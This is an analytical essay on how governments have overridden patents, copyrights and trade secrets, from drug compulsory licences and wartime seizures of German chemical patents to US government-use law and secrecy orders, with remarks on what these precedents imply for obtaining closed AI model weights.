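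Brazil deliberately used the threat of compulsory licences. *Modeling HIV/AIDS Drug Price Determinants in Brazil* lists it among the strategies that sustained the country's HIV treatment programme, together with central purchasing and local production of unpatented drugs. Average drug spending per patient fell by more than 73% between 1998 and 2004, but the threat accounted for only part of that fall. Thailand went further and issued a licence for the cancer drug imatinib that would take effect only if the manufacturer, Novartis, stopped supplying it free to patients under the public health scheme.

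Private campaigners have sometimes had the same effect. Vertex, the only company with rights to a class of cystic fibrosis drugs, has charged hundreds of thousands of dollars per patient per year in many rich countries. The database includes six instances involving these drugs, and two of the campaigns ended in discounts.

Some of these companies might have cut their prices anyway, since governments and drug companies bargain all the time. Even so, the number of licences issued understates how much governments gain from being able to issue them. The threat of a licence depends on the government having another supplier. Merck knew that Brazil could turn to Indian factories that were already making efavirenz.

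### Retaliation, and whether it works

The Priority Watch List is part of the annual Special 301 report, in which the US Trade Representative names countries whose protection of intellectual property it considers inadequate. A listing is a warning that trade measures may follow, but it carries no automatic penalty. The United States can exert more pressure through tariff preferences, which it grants to developing countries voluntarily and can therefore withdraw without first winning a WTO case. A company can also retaliate on its own by withholding products, as Abbott did, which does the most harm where patients have no substitute.

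*Government use licenses in Thailand*, a history of the Thai policy with the same main title as the economic study, gives fear of political pressure and trade sanctions as one reason for the small number of licences, particularly among smaller developing countries. Colombia's experience supports this. In 2016 the country moved towards a licence for imatinib, and the United States and Switzerland objected. Dunn and colleagues report that the United States threatened to withdraw from Colombia's peace process. Colombia did not issue the licence.

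Colombia later issued a compulsory licence for the HIV drug dolutegravir, after voters elected a left-wing government in 2022. Silva Carvajal, Pínzon Zakzuk and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of the First Compulsory Licence in Colombia for a Medicine*, report that the price fell from 410,000 to 14,000 pesos. They work for organisations that support the policy, one of which defended the licence in court, but the size of the fall is consistent with what happened in India. The earlier threat did not permanently deter Colombia, just as the American reaction in 2007 did not stop Thailand from licensing four more drugs.

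Voluntary licences also help explain the fall in the number of compulsory licences. Baker (2025), in *Report on Compulsory Licensing Provisions in the National Patent Legislation*, links the fall to the Medicines Patent Pool, which since 2010 has negotiated voluntary licences that let generic manufacturers supply poorer countries. Governments that could buy cheap HIV drugs under these agreements had less need to override the patents. Baker also found that all 15 countries in the study, most of them middle-income, already had compulsory licensing laws, but political pressure, technical capacity and market size also affected whether they used them.

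Fear of retaliation has probably prevented some licences, but nobody knows how many, because the database doesn't include licences that ministries considered but dropped before announcing them. The recorded cases suggest that American pressure makes issuing a licence politically harder, but not prohibitively so, at least for a middle-income country whose government is committed to the policy. They are weaker evidence about small countries that depend heavily on American trade or aid.

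### Covid-19

In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend the TRIPS rules on patents, copyright, industrial designs and undisclosed information for technology needed against Covid-19. The suspension would have lasted until most of the world was immune. The United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom opposed it, and the sponsors later limited the proposal to health products and set a minimum term of three years. In May 2021 the United States changed its position to support a waiver for vaccines only.

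The decision that ministers adopted in June 2022 was much narrower. As Li and Guo explain, it covers patents needed to produce and supply Covid-19 vaccines, but not treatments. Any developing country may use it for five years, although ministers encouraged those that could already make vaccines to give up the option. Its main benefit is that a country can export vaccines made under a compulsory licence to other eligible countries without having to supply mainly its own market. Vaccines were no longer scarce when it was adopted, and no country appears to have used it.

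Governments also occasionally used their ordinary powers during the pandemic. Dunn and colleagues count only 13 instances for Covid-19 products, six of them in high-income countries. Hungary and Russia licensed the antiviral remdesivir, and Israel licensed lopinavir/ritonavir. According to Baker, the United States made the widest use of patents without consent, through its procurement powers. In 2021 Canada could not grant an application to make a vaccine for Bolivia because the vaccine was not on the list of products that Canadian law allows for such exports. The only export licence issued under Article 31bis, for HIV drugs that Canada sent to Rwanda, took nearly four years.

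Governments issued surprisingly few compulsory licences for an emergency on this scale, but that is weak evidence that they respected the companies' control. Vaccine makers needed know-how and raw materials as well as permission, so a patent licence would often have achieved little.

### The European Union's crisis licence

The pandemic led the European Union to pass *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), which took effect in January 2026. It lets the European Commission grant a single compulsory licence that is valid in every member state. Previously, a product made across several countries needed a licence in each.

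The Commission can use the power only after the EU has formally declared one of three kinds of crisis:

- The Commission has recognised a public health emergency at EU level.
- The Council, which represents the member governments, has activated the emergency framework for medical supplies.
- The Council has activated the emergency mode for the internal market, which covers disruption to trade and supply within the EU.

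The Commission must also conclude that the patented invention is needed to supply a product indispensable in the crisis, and that voluntary agreements or other means could not secure the product in reasonable time. The owner has a right to comment. In setting the payment, the Commission considers the licensee's expected revenue, what the parties might have agreed voluntarily, any public money behind the invention, and how much of its development costs the owner has recovered. The licence expires when the crisis ends, and the licensee may not export.

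The third trigger is not confined to health, so in principle the Commission could license a patented AI method during a serious disruption of the internal market. It could not obtain model weights this way. The regulation covers patents and closely related rights, does not cover copyright or database rights, and excludes defence products. Article 2 also rules out any duty to disclose trade secrets. An earlier draft, available on Parltrack's *Compulsory licensing of patents in crisis situations* page, would have had the Commission request disclosure of trade secrets to the licensee where "strictly necessary".

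### India's proposal for AI training data

In December 2025, an Indian government committee led by the industry department proposed a compulsory licence for AI training in a working paper on AI and copyright. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, developers could train models on any copyrighted work to which they had lawful access. Authors and publishers could not refuse, but would receive royalties set by law.

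The proposal has stalled. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had still not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court took a view more favourable to developers on 24 July 2026, when it refused to stop OpenAI from using articles by the news agency ANI while the agency's lawsuit continues. The judge provisionally found that training on them fell within an existing exception to copyright, and reasoned that developing a language model would be uneconomic if it required licences from many sources. If that view prevails, developers may often not have to pay rights holders.

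The proposal shows that a government can consider overriding intellectual property for AI in peacetime, without an emergency and for openly economic reasons. But authors and publishers would lose their right to refuse, while companies including OpenAI would gain. The licence would also cover only works that the developer can already obtain lawfully, so the same terms applied to AI models would not cover closed weights.

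### Why nearly all the cases are medicines

Dunn and colleagues searched only for licences on medicines, which partly explains why the record contains little else. Medicines also suit compulsory licensing unusually well. Patients who cannot afford a drug are easy to identify and can campaign for it, and a minister can point to the number of people who will get treatment. A drug is usually simple enough for another manufacturer to copy, and regulators can test whether the copy works. When Thailand and Brazil licensed efavirenz, Indian companies were already selling copies of it.

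A closed AI model lacks most of these features. The harm from not having it may be diffuse, such as slower growth or weaker cyber defences, and no generic manufacturer can supply the same weights, so a peacetime licence is less likely than the record for medicines suggests. But the Thai and Brazilian governments overrode patents to save tens of millions of dollars a year. A government that believed its security depended on a model would have a much stronger motive, so the rarity of drug licences is a poor guide to what it would do.

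## What have states at war done with enemy-owned technology?

Governments at war have a stronger motive to override intellectual property than governments trying to lower the price of a drug, and they have fewer reasons for restraint. The owner's home state cannot threaten to damage trade relations that have already ended, and few people in the seizing country will defend an enemy company. The American seizure of German chemical patents in the First World War is the case economists have studied most closely.

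### The Trading with the Enemy Act

Before the First World War, most of the dyes and many of the medicines sold in the United States came from Germany or from factories working under German patents. *Compulsory Licensing* (Moser and Voena, 2009) reports that German firms received 70 percent of the US patents granted for synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910. The same branch of chemistry produced explosives and poison gas. The naval blockade of Germany hindered imports from Germany, which stopped when the United States entered the war in April 1917.

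Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act that October. Its first version was fairly mild. The President could license American firms to use enemy-owned patents, but the licensee had to pay a royalty into the Treasury, which held the money in trust for the owner. The owner could sue the licensee for compensation within a year of the war's end. DuPont, for example, got a licence to three German patents in January 1918 and paid $61,884.98 for it. The Act also created an Alien Property Custodian, who took charge of enemy property in the United States and could at first sell it only to prevent waste.

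Congress removed most of these protections within thirteen months. In March 1918 it let the Custodian dispose of enemy property "as though he were the absolute owner". On 4 November, a week before the armistice, it expressly added patents to the property he could seize. By February 1919 the Custodian, A. Mitchell Palmer, had reported taking over nearly all known enemy property in the country, worth more than $500 million.

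Palmer wanted the chemical patents to go to American industry as a whole, so his staff worked with the manufacturers to set up a company, the Chemical Foundation, to buy the patents and license them. Chemical and dye firms bought the shares, but five trustees chosen at Palmer's direction held all the votes, and the charter capped ordinary dividends at 6 percent. The Act normally required a public auction, but the President's delegate approved a private sale, partly to keep the patents away from speculators and from buyers who could not use them. Francis Garvan, who succeeded Palmer as Custodian, signed the patents over to the Foundation while serving as its unpaid president.

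The Foundation paid $271,850 in all, or about $57 for each of the 4,764 patents it held in 1921, when it also held several hundred trademarks and copyrights. DuPont had paid over $20,000 apiece to use three of the patents, though it had presumably picked valuable ones. The Foundation offered non-exclusive licences on equal terms to American citizens and American-controlled companies, though its board could refuse or revoke a licence. It could also license the US government free of charge. It eventually collected nearly $700,000 in royalties, more than twice what it had paid.

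The US government later sued to undo its own sale, alleging that manufacturers had conspired to get the patents at nominal prices and protect a wartime monopoly. The lower courts found no conspiracy or fraud. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation, Inc* (1926), the US Supreme Court upheld the sale on broad grounds. It held that the Constitution does not prohibit the confiscation of enemy property and that Congress could authorise it without compensation, so whether the Foundation had paid a fair price made no difference to the former owners. The Court also held that Garvan's double role did not invalidate the sale, because he had no financial interest in the Foundation.

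Three German companies then tried to recover at least the royalties that DuPont owed for the period before the sale, but they lost that case too. In *Farbwerke v. Chemical Foundation* (1931), the US Supreme Court agreed with the lower courts that the Custodian had captured the right to the royalties along with the patents. Congress had promised in 1917 that the owners would be paid, but the promise did not last through the war. This is a reason to be careful with any wartime scheme that holds an owner's money in trust, because the government can amend the statute that promises payment.

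### The effect on invention

The seizure gave American firms access to some fields of German chemistry and not others, which lets economists estimate its effect. The published version of the American study, by Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, covers nearly 130,000 chemical inventions. The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, and Moser and Voena call a subclass "treated" if an American firm licensed at least one enemy patent in it. They then compare how the number of patents by American inventors changed in treated and untreated subclasses after 1918. The basic equation in their 2009 draft, slightly simplified, is:

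patents by US inventors = β × (treated subclass × after 1918) + γ × foreign patents + subclass effect + year effect + error

The subclass effect accounts for lasting differences between fields. The year effect accounts for anything that affected all of chemistry at once, such as new tariffs or better scientific training. With both accounted for, β measures the extra American patenting in treated subclasses after the seizure, which Moser and Voena estimate at about 20 percent.

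American firms chose which patents to license, so they may have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and Voena tested for this in the draft and found that firms had licensed most in fields where American invention was weak, which would make the estimate too low rather than too high. They also repeated the analysis using all the patents available for licensing, including those nobody licensed, and got broadly similar results. French inventors, who could not obtain these licences, showed no comparable increase in the same fields.

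This is good evidence that the licences helped American inventors in those fields. It is weaker evidence about the chemical industry as a whole, because firms may have moved chemists into those fields from others. Patent counts are also a poor measure of how soon a country can make the product, which is what a government at war usually cares about.

Baten, Bianchi and Moser (2017), in *Compulsory licensing and innovation*, found that after the German firms lost their American patents, those whose inventions had been licensed in the United States went on to produce about 30 percent more inventions. Two figures from earlier versions of the study compare research fields rather than firms. Smith School of Business' *When breaking patent rights is good for innovation* reports 38 percent from an early presentation, and a Cato Institute brief gives 28 percent from the 2015 draft.

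The 2015 draft used 79,591 German chemical patents from 1900 to 1930 in 212 research fields. In 101 of those fields, an American firm had licensed at least one patent. Some of the increase consisted of lower-quality patents that firms probably filed for strategic reasons. When the researchers counted only high-quality patents, judged by whether the owner kept paying renewal fees, the increase fell to 17 percent. The increase was largest in fields that had had little competition, so the most likely explanation is that new rivals pushed German firms to invent more.

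I would not conclude from this that overriding patents is harmless to innovation.

The Germans lost their patents once, in a war, but kept their home market and expertise, and were soon patenting in the United States again. Neither study tests what happens when a company expects governments to take each of its successful products, which would give it much less reason to invest in the next one.

### Why the patents took years to use

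Most of the American licences date from 1920 and 1921, but the largest rise in patent applications did not begin until about 1929. The delay was partly because the patents left out information needed to use the inventions. BASF's patents on the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertilisers and explosives, described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail. But BASF withheld details of the catalysts, which the process needs to work, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate it. In court proceedings in 1923, Louis Freedman, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia, tried to make the gout drug cinchophen by following a confiscated German patent and failed.

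American firms also had few people with the right experience. DuPont was struggling to catch up with German dye chemists when the recession of 1920 hit, and it cut its dye research staff from 565 to 217 in about six months. Moser and Voena found that a licence held by DuPont raised DuPont's later patenting about four times as much as a licence held by another firm. This suggests that chemists learned much more from making the product than from having the legal right to make it.

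### German know-how after 1945

After the Second World War, the Allies also sought German know-how. At Yalta in February 1945, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union planned extensive reparations from Germany, although each occupying power tended to follow its own policy (Cassidy 2019, *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*).

The American programme had begun in late 1944 as an effort to use German science and technology to shorten the war with Japan. According to an AbeBooks synopsis of the historian John Gimbel's 1990 book, it grew to cover industries with no military importance. Teams of experts from government agencies, trade associations and universities followed the armies into western Germany and visited hundreds of research institutions, technical schools and industrial sites. They collected documents, equipment and product samples, and looked for anything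 that might interest American companies. Project Paperclip, which brought Wernher von Braun and other rocket engineers to the United States, was one part of what Gimbel calls "intellectual reparations".

These methods got around the problem that had delayed American firms in the 1920s. An investigator who finds a gap in a document can question the engineer who wrote it, and a government can hire that engineer. But the Allies could do this only because their armies occupied the country, whereas in 1918 the Custodian had needed only control of the American patent register.

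Gimbel valued what the Allies took at about $10 billion. This figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude, because most of the material had no market price and its value to an American company depended on whether the company could use it. The figure also doesn't measure Germany's loss, because a firm whose process the Allies had copied still knew how to run it.

### Russia's Decree 299

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western countries imposed sanctions, and Russia retaliated partly through intellectual property, although Russia and those countries are not formally at war.

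The legal basis is Article 1360 of Russia's Civil Code, which lets the government authorise the use of a patented invention without the owner's consent if it notifies the owner promptly and the owner receives commensurate compensation. The article originally covered only defence and security. According to Gowling WLG's *Russia, February 2021* (2021), the government had never used it before it licensed Gilead's antiviral remdesivir to the Russian company Pharmasintez during the pandemic. Wolters Kluwer's *Russia* adds that Pharmasintez had first tried several times to get a licence from Gilead. In 2021 Russia added the protection of citizens' life and health as a ground, and set the standard payment at 0.5 percent of the licensee's revenue from the invention.

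Decree 299 of 6 March 2022 cut this payment to zero for owners connected with states that Russia calls "unfriendly", among them the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and all EU members. DLA Piper's *Russian Government Assumes Broad Powers to Curtail IP Rights* explains that citizenship, place of incorporation, main place of business or main source of profit is enough of a connection. The *Background Paper on the Zero Remuneration Rate* (2022) by FIPS, an institute of the Russian patent office Rospatent, instead describes the zero rate as applying to owners who themselves "commit unfriendly actions". A Western company that stayed in Russia and kept supplying it would lose its payment on the first reading but not on the second.

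The sums are small, since a manufacturer with sales of a billion roubles would have owed five million at the old rate. That rate, 0.5%, is the same one Thailand set for its first three drug licences. The change matters more as a statement that owners from certain countries are entitled to no compensation.

Decree 299 changes only what a patent owner from these countries receives when the Russian government has authorised the use under Article 1360. A company that copies a patented product without this authorisation still infringes the patent, and the owner can sue. Ten days after the decree, the Russian law firm Gorodissky (2022) corrected some media reports that Russia had abolished payment for infringing patents from these countries.

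The reports may have gained credibility from a separate law, No. 46-FZ, which Russia adopted two days after the decree. It lets the government list goods to which intellectual property rules, including those on trademarks and copyright, do not apply. This power is much wider than Article 1360, but the trade ministry's May 2022 list was for parallel imports, meaning genuine products that the owner had sold abroad and someone else brought into Russia. It did not authorise copying. Some judges went further than the legislation. A court in the Kirov region refused to enforce the Peppa Pig trademarks because of British sanctions, but an appeal court reversed the decision that June.

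### Does the decree breach TRIPS?

Olga Gurgula, who had earlier argued for compulsory licences of vaccine secrets, writes in *Invoking Article 73 TRIPS in good faith* (2023) that Decree 299 plainly breaches the agreement in three ways. Owners from countries that Russia considers unfriendly receive nothing, while Russian owners and owners from other countries still receive 0.5 percent, which breaks both of the agreement's rules against discrimination. The zero payment also breaks the rule on adequate remuneration, which has no exception for hostile states.

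Rospatent's institute replies that the government can act only in an emergency, that other countries have similar laws, and that the mechanism rests on Article 30 of TRIPS. This reasonably defends Article 1360 but not the zero rate. Article 30 allows limited exceptions to patent rights. If it covered ordinary compulsory licences, the conditions in Article 31 would serve little purpose.

Russia's better defence would be the security exception. Gurgula argues, attractively, that a state cannot in good faith rely on an emergency it created by invading its neighbour. But the panel in the Ukrainian transit dispute accepted Russia's defence without asking who was to blame for the emergency, so Gurgula has to argue that the panel was wrong. A narrower objection may be more promising. Most Western drug companies still operate in Russia with the government's permission, which makes it harder for Russia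 to explain how refusing to pay them protects its security.

### What Russia has licensed since

The government has used Article 1360 sparingly. It issued a second remdesivir licence, which did not mention payment, the day before Decree 299. The main case since then is semaglutide, the active ingredient in Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug Ozempic. The Danish company stopped supplying Ozempic in March 2023, and that December the government licensed two Russian manufacturers, Geropharm and Promomed, according to GxP News' *Russian court grants Biokhimik compulsory licence for Novo Nordisk’s semaglutide patents* (2026). It later licensed a third, PSK Pharma. GxP News' *The Supreme Court of Russia allowed the production of Ozempic versions* (2025) reports that Novo Nordisk challenged later orders and lost. In December 2025 the government issued new permissions to PSK Pharma and Promomed. PSK Pharma's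 expires at the end of 2026, according to GxP News' *Two more Russian pharma companies granted permission to use semaglutide patents* (2026). The government has also licensed the antibiotic tedizolid to PSK Pharma, as Rusbiopharm's *Russian Government Extends Compulsory Licenses for Three PSK Pharma Drug Products* reports.

Kommersant's *Изобретателей не спросят* (2026) cites a count of ten government orders in two years, covering essentially two drugs. That is very few for a country in a prolonged confrontation with most of the owners' home states.

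Denmark is on Russia's list of unfriendly states, so under the zero rate Novo Nordisk should have received nothing. But The Pharma Letter's *Russian generics producers start paying compensations to Novo Nordisk* (2025) reports that PSK Pharma and Promomed made their first payments, of an undisclosed amount, to the company. An undated notice from PharmEco, a Russian group of companies, describes payments of 0.5 percent into special rouble accounts. Russia seems to have softened the zero rate in practice, though it is unclear whether the government has formally repealed it.

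Russian companies can also ask a court for a compulsory licence without using Decree 299. The courts have been inconsistent. Kommersant's *Конец эпохи легких лицензий* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Moscow court refused Geropharm a licence for risdiplam, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, because supplies were stable and production had moved to Russia. But in the autumn Promomed's subsidiary Biokhimik won licences for two of ViiV Healthcare's HIV drugs. The health ministry had told the lower court that there was no shortage of one of them, dolutegravir. ITPCru's *Russia* (2026) notes that Biokhimik had offered a royalty of 1.7 percent, more than three times the government rate.

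The Russian government is now considering a broader plan, which Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak described in March 2026. It would put the intellectual property of foreign companies that had left Russia under a temporary manager, who would license it to Russian manufacturers. Ministries were still discussing the plan in November. The head of the business association Delovaya Rossiya has since asked President Putin to start with 25 Western drugs, including some from Pfizer, Gilead and Eli Lilly, and to let Rospatent manage the rights, according to Meduza's *Russian business lobby asks Putin to put Western drug patents under temporary* (2026). The government was still reviewing this proposal at the start of December.

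Such a manager would closely resemble the American Custodian of 1918. Article 1360 requires the government to justify each licence by an urgent need, whereas a manager could take over a whole portfolio and decide later who may use it. Russian manufacturers have reason to be wary, since some make foreign drugs under voluntary agreements that depend on the owners' cooperation. The international drug makers' association in Russia has warned that the proposal could put those partnerships at risk.

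## What powers have governments used over their own companies' technology?

A home state can tax, regulate, hire and prosecute its own companies. TRIPS largely does not constrain what it can take from them, so the limits come from its own law. The United States has unusually explicit laws on the subject and is home to the developers with the strongest closed models.

### Government use of patents and copyright

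The statute that lets the US government use any US patent without permission, 28 U.S.C. § 1498, began as a remedy for inventors. Before 1910, a patent owner could sue the federal government for using an invention only if the two had an implied contract. Congress then allowed suits for compensation, but the law did not mention contractors. In March 1918, the Supreme Court held that a patent owner could sue a shipyard building destroyers for the Navy. Congress amended the law that July to make the owner sue the United States instead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) recounts this history and quotes a later Supreme Court ruling that the amendment was meant to relieve the contractor "entirely from liability of every kind".

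An agency does not have to negotiate first or show an emergency. The owner's only remedy is to sue in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner cannot get an injunction or the triple damages that a court can award against a private infringer. Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, independent inventors, non-profit organisations and companies with no more than 500 employees can sometimes recover their legal costs, but a large AI developer would have to pay its own.

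Congress extended the scheme to copyright in 1960 and later to plant varieties, chip layouts and certain designs. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and they cannot recover damages meant to punish the government. Law360's *Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Copyright Award Against Gov't* reports that an appeals court threw out an award over unauthorised copies of software for a military health records project, partly because the trial judge had increased it for wilful infringement.

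Section 1498 does not list trade secrets or explain their omission, but its scheme would fit them badly. It replaces a suit for infringement with a suit for money, which makes sense for a right that anyone infringes by using the protected thing. A trade secret gives its owner no such right. The statute also gives agencies no power to search a laboratory or copy a file, which they would need to obtain the secret. The federal law that lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets exempts otherwise lawful government activity, so an owner whose secret the government has taken usually has to rely on a contract or the Constitution.

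### Who pays for Moderna's vaccine

In August 2020 the US Army agreed to buy Covid-19 vaccines from Moderna, and the contract included the standard clause authorising the company to use any US patent. Moderna delivered about 500 million doses for roughly $8.2 billion. Two smaller companies, Arbutus and Genevant, held patents on the tiny fat globules that carry the vaccine's genetic instructions into cells, and sued Moderna in 2022. Moderna replied that under § 1498 the two companies should have sued the government.

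The statute protects a contractor only if the work is both authorised by the government and done "for the Government". In February 2026 Judge Joshua Wolson ruled that most of the doses failed the second condition. IPWatchdog's *Judge Wolson Issues Key Summary Judgment Ruling on Eve of Trial* (2026) reports that he held the use must benefit the government itself, not the patients who receive the vaccine. Moderna was therefore protected only for about six million doses given to federal employees, which left it open to patent claims over the other 494 million.

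The companies settled a month later, days before the trial. Moderna agreed to pay $950 million, plus up to $1.3 billion if it loses an appeal on § 1498, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). Arbutus and Genevant have also sued the United States.

The Department of Justice supported Moderna in the appeal, even though a win for Moderna would leave the government facing the patent claims. It argued that the Army had bought the doses and decided how to use them, so the purchase was for the government regardless of who received the injections. It also argued that if courts could second-guess this, contractors would charge more to cover the risk, and a patent owner might get an injunction against an emergency programme. Mossoff, in *Amicus Brief in Arbutus v. Moderna*, defends the ruling, arguing that private companies distributed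 the doses for private citizens to use.

The government has the better argument. Armies buy many things to protect the public, and a destroyer bought for that purpose is still the Navy's. The government's reading also still excludes some work from the phrase "for the government." It would not protect an oil company that drills under a federal lease with federal approval, for example, because the company drills for itself. The appeals court seemed sympathetic to the government at a hearing in November. Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'* describes one judge repeatedly asking why the vaccine work did not qualify. The court had not ruled by early December.

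The Army got its vaccines regardless of which side wins. The narrower reading would matter more if a government wanted a contractor to run a patented AI method as a public service, because under that reading the patent owner could ask a court to stop the contractor.

### The aircraft pool and the founding of RCA

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, contractors did not yet have the protection of § 1498, and the government was about to order thousands of aircraft. The Wright-Martin company owned the Wright brothers' patent on controlling an aeroplane in flight, and its rival Curtiss owned other important patents. Wright-Martin had asked every manufacturer for 5 percent of its sales, or at least $10,000 a year.

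In March 1917, Congress gave the War and Navy departments $1 million to acquire basic aircraft patents, if necessary by condemnation, a forced purchase at a price that a court can set. A federal advisory committee on aeronautics then worked out an alternative with the manufacturers. That July, the manufacturers formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, whose members could use one another's aircraft patents. A member paid $200 for each aircraft it built, of which $135 went to Wright-Martin and $40 to Curtiss, until each had received $2 million or its patents had expired. After public criticism, the association halved the fee in 1918.

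The aircraft patent owners signed a contract, so the government did not formally override their rights. But they knew that it could condemn their patents and that it was almost the only customer for aircraft. They gave up the power to shut out competitors but kept a fixed income. Some historians doubt that patent disputes were delaying production. If they are right, the government used the war to get a lower price. The pool lasted until an antitrust settlement in 1975, decades after it had served its purpose.

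Radio had a worse patent problem. In 1916 a court found that Lee de Forest's three-element vacuum tube, which amplified weak signals, infringed a patent owned by the American Marconi company. Marconi could not make the tube either, because de Forest had patented the improvement. The Navy took over the country's commercial radio stations in April 1917. It told its suppliers to use whatever patents they needed and promised to handle any claims. For the rest of the war, manufacturers could combine inventions that no single company had the right to use together.

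The Navy wanted to keep control of radio in peacetime, but Congress would not pass a bill to allow it. In the spring of 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell its Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the time, to the British Marconi company. Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper of the Navy urged General Electric not to sell, because Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables. General Electric agreed, and in October it set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which bought American Marconi. RCA's charter limited foreign ownership to 20 percent of its shares, and Bullard sat in on its board meetings. By 1921 agreements with AT&T, Westinghouse and others had given RCA access to most of the important American radio patents.

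The Navy had asked General Electric, not ordered it, and paid it nothing. The company lost a large foreign sale but gained the leading position in American radio. American Marconi had much less choice. It was an American corporation with valid patents, but the Navy regarded it as an arm of a British company and still controlled its stations. Its shareholders accepted shares in RCA.

### Atomic energy and Power Jets

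The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the country. The Act banned patents on inventions useful solely for producing fissionable material or for using it in a weapon, and revoked any that already existed. If an invention also had other uses, its patent stayed in force but no longer covered these two. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to report it to the Commission.

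The Act promised just compensation for the rights it revoked. Owners applied to a Patent Compensation Board, which the Commission appointed from its own staff. The board considered how new and useful the invention was, what it had cost to develop, and whether federal money had paid for the research. Enrico Fermi and several Italian colleagues had patented a way of using slowed neutrons to make radioactive materials, which was essential to producing plutonium. In 1953, after years of negotiation, the government paid $300,000 for it, compared with the cost of about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

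The Act also created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their materials. This information is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company and has never dealt with the government. In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors and patent civilian nuclear technology, but it kept the secrecy rules and the ban on weapons patents.

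Britain nationalised a jet engine company instead of abolishing a class of patents. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, had founded the company, Power Jets, with private backers in 1936 to develop the jet engine. By 1944 the government was paying for nearly all its work and had passed its designs to other manufacturers. Whittle had suggested nationalising the whole jet industry, but Stafford Cripps, the minister for aircraft production, nationalised only Power Jets, for £135,500, and left Rolls-Royce and de Havilland in private hands. The state company soon had to stop building engines, and Whittle and many of his engineers resigned. Whittle, who had surrendered his own shares, received a separate award of £100,000 in 1948.

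The two cases differ in how much the state still needed from the owner. The Commission already had the laboratories, the materials and most of the scientists, so it lost little by removing private rights. Britain bought a team whose main value was its experience and then lost much of that team.

### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government stop inventors from publishing their own work. The patent office screens every application and sends the sensitive ones to a defence agency. If the head of the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent (Federal Register, 2026). An invention's commercial value is not grounds for an order. In 2012 the patent office asked for comments on whether to hold back inventions for economic security as well, but Congress has not extended the Act to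 cover it.

The mildest secrecy orders only restrict exports, while the strictest treat the patent application as classified. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely, and in a war or a declared national emergency it continues without renewal. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains that an inventor may be unable to raise money, test a product or license it, because each requires disclosing the invention. Deliberate disclosure can lead to two years in prison. An inventor who publishes or files abroad without permission may also lose any claim to compensation.

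Patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office issued 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and 145 of them were the mildest type. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a later total of 6,543.

Most of these orders cover inventions in which the government already had a stake. From 2020 to 2024, the patent office issued 674 new orders, only 76 of which were imposed on private inventors. The Act also applies to inventions that a company funded and owns entirely, but the government mainly uses it to keep secret the inventions it helped fund.

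Inventors can seek compensation, but it is hard to get. The agency can offer up to 75 percent of what it thinks is fair, and the inventor can accept that and sue for the rest. The inventor must prove an actual loss, and it is hard to show what customers would have paid for an invention they were never allowed to see. In *Constant v. United States* (1980), a court accepted that lost financing and licensing deals could count as losses, but the inventor recovered nothing after trial because the evidence was too speculative. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled in 2015 for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page.

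Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act apply only to inventions disclosed in patent applications. Developers do not apply for patents on their weights, so the Act cannot reach them. A law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act's rules for Restricted Data could cover weights, because it would apply to the information itself.

### Trade secrets and the Takings Clause

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this rule protects trade secrets.

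Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its research on the safety of its pesticides before it could sell them. The EPA could then use the research to assess competitors' products and could publish some of it. Congress had changed the rules twice, so the Court divided the research by date:

- Before October 1972 the law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that the EPA would keep the research to itself, and there was no taking.
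- From then until September 1978 the law did promise confidentiality for research that a company marked as a trade secret. Using or publishing this research against that promise would be a taking.
- After September 1978 the law said openly how the EPA could use the research. Monsanto had accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell, so there was no taking.

The Court also refused to stop the EPA from using the research, even research from the middle period, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. Monsanto first had to go to arbitration over the price.

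Trade secrets may have firmer constitutional protection than patents. The Congressional Research Service (1989) described government use under § 1498 as taking a licence by eminent domain, the state's power to force owners to sell their property. But Musser notes that a federal appeals court held in 2006 that a patent owner could not bring a constitutional claim when the government infringed the patent. If that ruling is right, a patent owner's compensation depends on a statute that Congress could repeal.

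A developer that wanted compensation for its weights would first have to show that they are a trade secret, which should be easy for a closed model with good security. It would then have to show that the government's action affected the secret itself. Elon Musk's company xAI failed on this point when it challenged the California law on training-data summaries. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any trade secret, and xAI has appealed. An order to hand over weights would not raise this problem, because the weights are themselves the trade secret.

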